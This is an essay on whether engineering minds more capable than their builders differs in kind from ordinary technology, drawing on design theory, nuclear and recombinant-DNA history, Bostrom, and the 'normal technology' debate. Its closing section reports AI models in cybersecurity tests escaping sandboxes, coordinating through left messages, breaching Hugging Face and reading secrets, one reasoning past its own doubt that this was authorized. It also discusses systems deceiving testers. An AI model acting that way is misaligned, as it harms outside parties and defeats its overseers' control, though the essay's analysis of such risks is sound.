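# Does engineering minds more capable than their builders differ in kind from ordinary science and technology?

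## Science, technology and how devices are ordinarily designed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do mental tasks, such as playing chess, translating or proving theorems. Several companies now aim to build machines that would do nearly all such tasks better than any person can. Some writers hold that building a mind more capable than one's own differs in kind from the rest of science and technology, and carries its own risk of unforeseen consequences. Others hold that it is technology like any other, and that engineers can make it safe by the same means that made boilers and aircraft safe. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact account of the ordinary case, in which people who understand a device design it, test it and fix its faults.

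### What is and what is to be

Philosophers were slow to examine the difference between science and technology. Science grew out of philosophy in the seventeenth century and kept philosophers' attention afterwards, but engineering had no such tie and was easily seen as merely applied science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, when the analytic philosophy of technology took shape in the 1960s, one of its first questions was how exactly science and technology differ. Philosophers in the field gave a radical answer and a moderate one.

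The radical answer came from the philosopher Henryk Skolimowski in 1966 and from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, in 1969. Skolimowski held that science concerns what is and technology concerns what is to be. He wrote that "in technology we create a reality according to our design" (quoted in Miller, *Putting Science to Work*, 2007). Simon said almost the same thing, that the scientist asks how things are and the engineer asks how they ought to be in order to function.

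Mario Bunge, a philosopher trained in physics, gave the moderate answer, also in 1966. He held that technology is applied science, but that its theories are of two kinds. Substantive theories are about the thing acted on, and are largely applications of scientific theories, as when the theory of flight applies fluid dynamics to wings. Operative theories are about the action itself, such as how best to spread a fleet of aircraft over its routes. No science supplies operative theories ready-made, but the people who develop them work as scientists do, with models and idealisations that they correct against data.

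These answers are mostly compatible, because Skolimowski and Simon describe what technology aims at, while Bunge describes how it gets there. A bridge designer wants to build something that does not yet exist, which is the radical point, and uses mechanics to do it, which is the moderate one. We can therefore accept both and define science as the attempt to find out how things are, which produces explanations and predictions, and technology as the making and use of things to bring about a wanted state of affairs.

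### From a wish to a kettle

Engineering textbooks present design as a series of translations, each from a vaguer description to a more exact one. The design of an electric kettle is one example.

Designing a device ordinarily begins with a need, such as hot water for tea without having to stand over a stove. The engineer turns this into functional requirements, a list of what the device must do: boil a litre in under three minutes, switch itself off at the boil, survive being switched on empty, and have a handle that stays cool enough to hold. The client would probably have mentioned only the first. Engineers write out the full list because customers tend to focus on one or two features and leave out what those features need in order to be useful.

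The engineer next sets the design specifications, the physical parameters of the parts that matter. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kilojoules, so heating a litre from 20 to 100 °C takes about 335 kilojoules. Doing this in 180 seconds requires about 1.9 kilowatts. Some heat escapes, so the engineer specifies a 2.2-kilowatt element. For the switch, the engineer chooses a disc of two metals that expand at different rates. When steam reaches the disc, it bends and snaps the contacts open. A second disc under the base does the same if the element runs dry. The engineer puts all this into a blueprint, with every detail that a factory needs.

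Once the blueprint is finished, someone has to build a prototype and test it. Suppose a tester leaves the kettle's lid open. The steam drifts into the kitchen and never reaches the disc, so the kettle boils until it is empty. The engineer can revise the specifications, for example by widening the steam channel, or go back further and revise the requirements, which had not mentioned open lids. Someone then builds another prototype. In current practice, engineers also consider what happens after the sale, up to the recycling of the parts.

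Miller points out that a scientific law typically has the form "whenever A, then C", where A is a cause and C its effect. The engineer wants C and has to find some A that people can bring about. Deduction will not produce it, since the laws have endless consequences and nearly all of them are irrelevant, so someone has to guess. Miller concludes that science is "technologically sterile", which seems too strong. Where the law is an equation, the engineer can work backwards from the effect, as when calculating the element's power, 1.9 kilowatts, from the wanted three minutes. But Miller is right that the equation helps only after somebody has thought of putting a hot wire in the water.

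Engineers must also choose between designs that all work. A faster kettle costs more, and a lighter one breaks sooner. The philosopher Maarten Franssen has argued that this problem has the same structure as voting, with criteria in place of voters, and that a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem therefore applies, so no general method of combining the rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. If so, "the best design" often has no strict meaning, and engineers cannot settle trade-offs just by adding up scores. People have to decide how much weight to give safety against speed and price.

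The scheme is most idealised at its start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority of design tasks begin with a customer's wish for a particular thing. Engineers set many of the others themselves, often because they see something to improve in an existing product.

### What the designers know

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, tried to say what the people who go through this sequence have in their heads. Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) draws on aircraft design in the middle of the twentieth century, and its thesis, which Schmidt (2014) quotes, is that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge". Vincenti sorted the knowledge that goes into design under six headings:

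- **Fundamental design concepts:** the operational principle of a device, and its normal configuration, meaning the arrangement that engineers commonly agree embodies the principle best. For the kettle, that is an element in the base and a switch by the handle.
- **Criteria and specifications:** the quantitative objectives, such as a litre in three minutes.
- **Theoretical tools:** everything from pure mathematics to assumptions that engineers know to be false and find useful anyway.
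- **Quantitative data:** measured values, such as the heat that water absorbs, and prescribed ones, such as a minimum thickness of insulation.
- **Practical considerations:** what follows from how a factory will make the thing and how people will treat it, including that they leave lids open.
- **Design instrumentalities:** procedures, ways of thinking, and judgement.

Vincenti knew that this map left out production and maintenance. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues argue in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* that the map also lacks a proper place for methods, the explicit step-by-step procedures that engineers learn and pass on. One of their examples, which matters for safety, is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how a design might fail, how likely and severe each failure would be, and how anyone would detect it. Regulators, particularly in aerospace, make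 certain methods compulsory.

The operational principle is the most important item on the list. It is the way a device fulfils its function, as its designers understand it. The term seems to go back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in 1958, and philosophers have not settled on one definition, but the difference between a knife and a cutter illustrates the idea. A cutter is anything that cuts, such as a wire, a water jet or a welding torch. A knife cuts in one particular way, which its designers understand. A perpetual motion machine has a clear function but no operational principle, so nobody has been able to build one.

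Because the kettle's designer knows that the switch depends on steam reaching a disc, the designer can work out that an open lid is a hazard before any kitchen fills with steam, and can see what to change. Someone who had merely found a kettle that worked could only try it in one situation after another. (Much of present-day AI comes out of training, the automatic adjustment of a model's numerical parameters until its outputs score well on a chosen measure, and how far its builders know the operational principle of the result is a real question.)

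### Which comes first

Technology is not simply applied science, because people have often built working devices before anyone had the science to explain them. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful steam engine to use a piston and cylinder. Steam filled the cylinder, cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston into the partial vacuum. Early engines of this sort turned about half a percent of the energy in their fuel into useful work, and no one knew how much better an engine could get. More than a century later, the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote that the theory of steam engines was still "very little understood" and that people were trying to improve them "almost by chance". Carnot's book on the problem, published in 1824, created the science of thermodynamics, as Norton explains in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*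 (2021). It led to a limit on the efficiency of any heat engine, however well designed. In modern terms, an engine that draws heat at absolute temperature *T*ₕ and gives off waste heat at *T*꜀ can turn at most the fraction 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ of the heat it draws into work. Between 100 °C and 20 °C that is about 21 percent.

The early builders of steam engines lacked a theory of heat, but they knew what pushed the piston. Their ignorance of the science was therefore different in kind from ignorance of a device's operational principle, which they did not lack.

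With the atomic bomb, by contrast, the scientific discovery came first. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had proposed the nuclear theory of the atom, dismissed the idea of getting power from transforming atoms as "moonshine". In December 1938 Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Lise Meitner and Otto Robert Frisch discovered that a heavy nucleus can split and release a great deal of energy. By March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had made some of the first calculations of how much fissile material a bomb would need, and the amount looked small enough for an aircraft to carry. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery that made it possible.

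Sometimes a scientific discovery and its technical use occur to the same person at once. De Vries describes such a case in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*. In 1967, at the Philips laboratory in the Netherlands, the chemist Else Kooi heated silicon under a layer of silicon nitride, hoping that the silicon underneath would oxidise. It didn't. Kooi saw immediately that transistors could therefore be made by using patches of nitride to control where oxide grew on a chip, and that this would give flatter and better insulated structures. A long struggle with cracks and unwanted ridges followed, and one of the ridges took several years to get rid of.

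### Who answers for the danger

If science and technology have different aims, they may also carry different responsibilities. The biologist Lewis Wolpert argued that they do in *Ethics don't come into it* (1998), a newspaper column. Wolpert held that scientific knowledge is free of values. It is neither good nor bad, for example, that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. Ethical problems arise when someone applies knowledge to make something. Wolpert did not think scientists should police these applications, because nobody can know in advance how a discovery might be used, and specialised knowledge does not qualify anyone to make ethical decisions on behalf of society. In his view, a scientist's main duty is to make public what the knowledge could do, so that everybody else can decide. Scientists who choose to work on weapons are answerable for that choice, as anyone would be.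 Wolpert also argued in *The Medawar Lecture 1998 Is science dangerous?* (2005) that scientists are not responsible for the technological applications of science.

The main objection is that much research has an application in view from the day it begins. Monbiot (1997), in *Science with Scruples*, had already raised it against Wolpert, with molecular biology in mind. Commercial funders were choosing the questions, and in some cases the same people followed a line of work all the way from the hypothesis to the market. To call the first half of that value-free and the second half value-laden was, for Monbiot, artificial. The lecture offers examples rather than any count of how common this is. And it leaves one part of Wolpert's view standing, since a gene sequence is no more wicked for having had a greedy sponsor. What it does damage is the idea that *looking for* the sequence is innocent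 when the searcher knows what the sponsor wants it for. (Some experiments are also dangerous in themselves, whatever anyone does with the results.)

In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Douglas uses "scientific isolationism" to mean the view that scientists may choose their projects without weighing the likely uses. Most people think that a firm selling household chemicals should consider whether its customers will make illegal drugs with them. Knowledge also has good and bad uses, so Douglas argues that anyone who would exempt scientists from considering those uses must justify the exemption. He thinks the best justification is a division of moral labour, in which scientists do the science and others look after its uses, but he finds that this supports only a much weaker isolationism that is of little practical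 help.

The history of fission suggests that Wolpert's first reason excuses researchers only while they cannot foresee a use for their work. It held in 1933, because if Rutherford could not see a use, it is hard to blame anyone for failing to plan for one. By 1940 it no longer held. The critical mass of a fissile material is a fact of pure physics, but Frisch and Peierls calculated it to find out whether somebody could build a bomb.

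### Minds more capable than their builders

People have long made things that outdo them at particular tasks. A crane lifts more than its builders can, and a pocket calculator multiplies faster. A mind more capable than its builders outdoes them at thinking in general, which includes working out both how things are and what to do about it. The comparison concerns results, so it does not matter here whether the machine is conscious. The machine should be compared with its builders working as a team with all their instruments, since a laboratory can do much that none of its members could do alone.

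The breadth of a system's superiority makes a large difference. A narrow system exceeds humans in only one field. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it played better than any of the engineers who had built it. But they knew its operational principle, which was to search through enormous numbers of positions and score them, and its superiority only allowed it to win at chess. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including the engineering that went into it and whatever skills its builders would use to test it, correct it or switch it off.

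Deep Blue played chess better than its builders, but it doesn't require a new theory of engineering. Many systems could fall between Deep Blue and a mind that surpasses its builders in every field. One might be well ahead of them in mathematics and programming, for example, but behind them in judging which results are worth having. If there is a difference in kind, it must arise somewhere along that range, as the superiority spreads into the fields that the builders rely on to keep a device safe.

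## What a difference in kind would mean, and who asserts or denies it

Long before computers existed, people suspected that machines might stop being mere tools. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country whose inhabitants once destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. A scholar had convinced them that machines were evolving far faster than animals and would come to rule their makers. Butler was applying Darwin's theory to steam engines, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

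*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea of accelerating progress to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would outdo people at every intellectual activity and so, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts, would be the last invention that humans ever needed to make. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued in 1983 that a transformation of this sort was bound to come. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to get there first because the advantage would be so great.

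### Bostrom's list

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that superintelligence "is not just another technology" and listed eight unusual things about it. Some describe a very large effect, and others a new sort of device.

Faster progress in every other field would be an effect of superintelligence. Bostrom expected it to develop molecular manufacturing, space probes and cures for ageing, along with much that nobody has yet thought of. Electricity and computing also sped up other fields, so this would be a familiar kind of change, even if enormously larger. The same goes for the suggestion that AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days instead of years. Good's "last invention", which Bostrom also lists, is only partly an effect, because it implies that people would no longer do the inventing.

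The remaining five items are about structure. A superintelligence could produce a more advanced one by designing better hardware and rewriting its own source code. Artificial minds would be easy to copy. They might be autonomous agents that make their own plans. Their motives need not resemble human ones. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might devote itself to serving humanity, or to making paperclips while resisting every attempt to change that goal. Artificial minds might also think so differently from people that they would avoid common human errors and make others that no person would make.

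These five are not equally new. AI is as easy to copy as a spreadsheet because both are software, but a copy of an AI can do skilled work, so the number of skilled workers would depend on the supply of computers rather than on twenty years of upbringing. Self-improvement has a distant precedent in machine tools, which make the parts for better machine tools, although a person designs the better tool. Autonomy and arbitrary motives are the furthest from ordinary engineering. An ordinary machine such as a kettle has a function its designers gave it, but it can't plan how to keep running if someone unplugs it.

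Bostrom concluded that one should be wary of predicting the arrival of superintelligence from the history of earlier breakthroughs. This sits awkwardly with the tradition behind it. Adams and Vinge, and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil, reached their conclusions by extrapolating from exactly that history, whether of coal or of microchips. If a break with the past makes the past a bad guide, then the curves are poor evidence that a break is coming. The list itself does not need them, because it argues from what a superintelligence would be like. (Bostrom brings in growing hardware performance only when discussing how soon it might happen.)

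### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. Someone could accept the description of a 2025 chatbot and still reject the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the prediction to the median outcome, leave out military AI, and decline to say what comes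 after the world they describe, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers.

Much of the argument depends on separating capability from power. Narayanan and Kapoor think "intelligence" is too ill-defined to put species on a single scale, and is the wrong thing to measure. They would measure power instead, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the climate. By the same reasoning, an AI system could be extremely capable and have very little power, if people gave it none.

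To escape human control, an AI would have to turn its capability into power and then use that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a superintelligence view, which holds that AI may become an autonomous agent more capable than humanity. People who hold this view doubt that anyone can stop capability from turning into power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making a powerful system pursue what its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they have little faith in alignment as the main defence. They would instead keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power, using mostly familiar measures: audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, and the computer security rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires.

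They also hold that an AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that there is no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They admit exceptions where speed is decisive. In chess, for example, a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. But they think such cases are rare, and that in many other fields people already perform about as well as the randomness of the world allows. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

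I think the comparison proves less than it seems to. People with an AI can do more than the AI alone only if it works for them, and whether it will is what is in dispute. A firm gains nothing from the skill of an accountant who is embezzling from it. The comparison is fairer if people check the stronger AI with a different one that they have reason to trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor do mention using simpler, more reliable systems to oversee more capable ones. How well this works must depend on how much more capable the stronger system is.

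Narayanan has since put the point less absolutely. In a July talk to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described a race between people augmented by AI and AI systems acting alone, and said that people can make sure they win. The 2025 essay had come close to ruling out a win for AI systems by definition, whereas the talk expresses a hope that depends on what people do. Narayanan also said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI systems that build their own successors.

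### Replies

Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, replied at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They dispute six theses of the essay: that AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that some risks are speculative enough to set aside, and that non-immediate risks need no preparation.

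The two sides disagree about how quickly AI is spreading in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. Such failures make hospitals cautious, which slows adoption. The AI Futures Project replies that cautious institutions are the wrong place to look, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking any institution. A chatbot is general and humanlike enough that a doctor can consult it like a colleague. This is decent evidence that AI can spread fast, but much weaker evidence that AI is a different kind of thing, because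 plenty of ordinary products have spread fast.

The reply on superintelligence is more relevant and borrows from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though size has many dimensions and a long thin snake is hard to rank against a person. Likewise, Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, even if it may make no sense to ask whether he was cleverer than Einstein, and nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing that. This refutes the claim that intelligence is too ill-defined to compare. It doesn't address the distinction between capability and power, since a jumbo jet with no fuel is still very large but can't fly.

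The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised a different objection in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He said that a change on the scale of electricity is already "pretty abnormal", and asked Narayanan to separate how fast the change comes from how large it ends up. The word "normal" does invite this objection. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, and explained that their target was exceptionalism about AI. They restated their thesis as a claim that a long causal chain lies between what AI can do and what it does to society, and called this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. A claim that weak seems unlikely to settle whether a particular machine is safe.

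Other writers give weight to both sides. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces on AI. Thompson takes it to mean that bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of chaos before regulation are all normal, because railways, engines and coal mines brought them too. Thompson then asked what follows if the essay is wrong and AI starts improving itself. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) goes further, rejecting the choice and proposing that people ask how far along AI is on both paths. By its tests, AI remains on the ordinary path as long as simple trends predict its performance and computing power, energy and data still limit it. These tests would be of some use to an investor, but they seem to measure the wrong thing for safety, because a system's scores could rise along a smooth curve while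 it became able to defeat the people testing it.

### Three meanings of "in kind"

Part of the trouble is that people use "different in kind" in at least three ways.

People who say AI differs in kind may mean that it has a property no earlier technology had. Thompson observes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) of a class of technology that "has never existed before" and that could arrive within two years. But every invention is new in some way, and most such novelties have nothing to do with safety. Novelty is also easy to dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) finds claims that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology "difficult to sustain". Automated planning, learning from feedback and the copying of software all have long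 histories, and computers were helping to design things well before the current models. The paper locates the difference in the combination, because one general-purpose system can now connect planning, tools, memory and action across many tasks. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the combination is a difference in kind, since familiar ingredients can make something new, as charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre did in gunpowder.

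A second meaning is that the track record of earlier technologies does not transfer to AI. Bostrom warned of this, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny it when they reason from electricity. Fisher and Severini argue that the prominent disputes about AI's future are largely disagreements about how technology changes over the long run, and are more philosophical than technical. This is persuasive as a description of forecasters, but a record can transfer for one purpose and not for another. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly forty years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the factories. Offices may take as long to adapt to AI, but that would not show whether anyone could switch the AI off. Where a record does not transfer, a designer needs to know why.

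The third meaning concerns that reason directly. Engineers rely on certain working assumptions when they make a device safe. AI differs in kind from ordinary technology if it makes at least one of these assumptions fail. If it only makes them harder to satisfy, the difference is one of degree.

An airliner's behaviour is much harder to foresee than a kettle's, but with enough wind tunnel tests, simulations and test flights, engineers learn what they need to know. The assumption that builders can foresee a device's behaviour takes more work to meet, but it still holds. It would fail if being in a wind tunnel made an aircraft fly differently from how it flies in service. More hours in the tunnel would then not help.

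This is the meaning to adopt, because safety methods are only as good as the assumptions they rest on. If a device could conceal its failures, engineers could still carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, but the resulting report might be wrongly reassuring. AI doesn't have to be the first technology to differ in kind in this sense, since a virus that escapes from a laboratory also breaks an assumption that holds for kettles.

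Some of the disagreement is about whether testing merely gets harder as systems become more capable, or fails. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a system that behaves well during testing and stops once it has enough power. They call this deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can examine the inside of the system and use other AI to help. On the superintelligence view, a sufficiently capable system would easily defeat any such check.

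### Six working assumptions

At least six working assumptions matter for a device like a kettle, a boiler or an aircraft.

1. People can keep research apart from use. A prototype kettle boils dry on a test bench, where it endangers nobody outside the room, and only later does anyone decide whether to sell it.
2. Builders know how the device works. They understand its operational principle, as the kettle's designer does.
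3. Builders can foresee what the device does, including in situations where they have not tried it. They need not foresee everything, but they can name the main hazards in advance.
4. The device does not act against its safeguards. A switch may stick or wear out, but the kettle does nothing to *make* it stick, and it does not look for another source of current once the switch has opened.
5. Failures are survivable and teach. When a kettle burns a kitchen down, investigators find the cause and the next model is better.
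6. Humans set the pace of improvement. The next model appears when people have designed it, so people can also wait until they have understood the last one.

The structural features Bostrom describes challenge several of these assumptions. Autonomy and arbitrary motives threaten the fourth, and self-improvement threatens the sixth. Alien ways of thinking at least make the third harder to satisfy. Easy copying bears on the fifth, because it could repeat one failure a million times at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's main arguments, by contrast, support two of the assumptions. Their claim that risk arises at deployment supports the first, and their claim that systems have to earn trust in stages supports the fifth.

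The second assumption has no counterpart in the 2003 list. Bostrom expected the designers of a superintelligence to specify its original motivations, and recommended building it with an explicit top goal. He worried, among other things, that well-meaning programmers would make an error in designing the goal system, but he took for granted that somebody would design one.

Engineers can sometimes manage without one of the six assumptions. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work. They rely on the other assumptions instead: they know from long experience roughly what a dose will do, someone watches the patient throughout, and the drug does not try to deceive whoever is watching. A single failed assumption is therefore enough for a difference in kind, but the danger depends on which of the others still hold.

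## Whether AI research can be kept apart from its use

Wolpert's view that scientists may leave the ethics of applications to others depends on the first working assumption, because it makes sense only if finding something out is separate from using it. For most devices, the two are separate. An aircraft designer learns about a wing from equations, then from a small model in a wind tunnel, and only then from a full-sized aircraft with a pilot inside. Tests on the model reveal most of the dangerous problems before the pilot flies.

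Researchers cannot study a mind more capable than themselves before they build and run it. They have no theory that predicts in any detail what a trained model will be able to do, and a smaller model is a poor stand-in because it lacks the abilities they most need to know about. When the full model carries out a task in a test, it does what it would do for a customer, with the same parameters. A test therefore differs from use only in what the system can reach and whom it can affect. Training overlaps with use too, because developers now train many models by having them carry out long tasks with software tools, so a model may be acting on real computers before anyone has begun to evaluate it.

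Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI are realised when it is deployed, not when it is developed. They say that people can intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects on society, and so need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development". They apply this even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it. Rewriting its own code does not give a model a bank account, for example, or permission to run a power station.

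People who separate AI research from its use have good evidence that deployment produces risks of its own. AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to have fed in some users. The election manipulation that many people had predicted had not materialised by 2025. Researchers could not have learned this in a laboratory, because it depends on what millions of people do with chatbots at home. But this doesn't show that development is harmless, and some older experiments were dangerous from the start.

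### Experiments that were themselves the hazard

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how to build a fission bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases more heat, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. A test in an empty desert would then be as deadly as an attack on a city. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the work went on.

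The full argument is in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller from August 1946. (Five bombs had gone off by then without setting fire to the air, so the question mattered mainly for larger bombs to come.) A fire spreads only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. Here the gain would come from pairs of nitrogen nuclei fusing into magnesium and helium, which releases about 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) each time. The loss would come from hot electrons radiating energy away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore estimated how one ratio varies with temperature:

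safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The reaction dies out as long as the ratio is above 1. The ratio stayed above 1 at every temperature, even on extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. It fell to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much. At such temperatures the electrons would also lose energy in a way the ratio left out, which would make a chain reaction impossible. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

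They could do this calculation because they knew how the bomb would heat the air and which reaction to worry about. Nobody has an equivalent for a capable mind, a number they could calculate beforehand that, if above 1, would guarantee it was safe to switch on. Even the bomb designers sometimes miscalculated. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Although the bomb was only being tested, not used in war, its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

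In the early 1970s, biologists faced a hazard they could not calculate. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might leave the laboratory inside a researcher and spread cancer.

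In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. One gave bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met with some lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next.

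They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. Physical containment included sealed cabinets and laboratories kept at low air pressure. Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One strain that biologists later bred for this needed nutrients that are scarce in the gut, and bile killed it. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into detailed guidelines, which it relaxed over the following years as evidence accumulated. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without a reported incident.

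That record could mean that the precautions worked, or that there had been little to fear. The second explanation seems more likely because the rules were later relaxed, though nobody in 1974 could have known it. Asilomar is at least a model of how to proceed without calculating the risk. The researchers stopped their work, agreed on containment, and loosened it as they learned more.

Containment can also fail. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox that escaped from a research laboratory in the same building. So the first working assumption already had exceptions in virology and weapons testing.

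### Society as the laboratory

Research and use also overlap after a product leaves the laboratory. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that introducing such a technology is an experiment on society. More forecasting won't remove this uncertainty, because some effects arise only as people and institutions adapt to the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about chatbots.

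If it is an experiment, the ethics of experiments on people should apply. Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics, and seven of the conditions concern avoiding harm. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. The experimenters should monitor what happens, be able and willing to change course or stop, and contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can. They should scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and do nothing that weakens society's ability to recover.

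Two more conditions concern doing good. The experimenters must have reason to expect a benefit, and it must be clear who is responsible for what. Another four protect people's autonomy. The subjects should know about the experiment, have a say in it and be able to withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. The last three concern justice. Vulnerable people need extra protection, the hazards and benefits should be shared fairly, and any harm should be reversible or, if it isn't, compensated.

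Few technologies could meet all sixteen conditions. For example, a person can hardly withdraw from a society that uses cars. The conditions are most useful for showing where an experiment falls short. In 2026 they became relevant to AI systems that nobody had yet introduced into society.

### Tests that reached outsiders

Developers test whether their models can attack computer systems to learn what safeguards a released version will need. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers often switch off the filters that would block such behaviour in a released product, to find out the most the model can do.

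OpenAI was running a test of this kind, called ExploitGym, when the most serious incident occurred. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but could install software packages through an internal service. OpenAI meant each copy of a model to work alone, but copies of an unreleased research model left messages for one another, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and searched for the answers.

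They broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. One copy wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then argued itself out of the objection. Some others refused to take part. Most of the copies had found the right answers days earlier, so the break-in did not improve their scores, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had got the answers.

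Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected it only after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that in late May one of its teams saw a model leaving messages and reaching the internet during training. It called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models' behaviour and its own failure to apply its usual safeguards to internal tests.

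The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found, and the company added a fourth incident in September. In all four, Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open by mistake.

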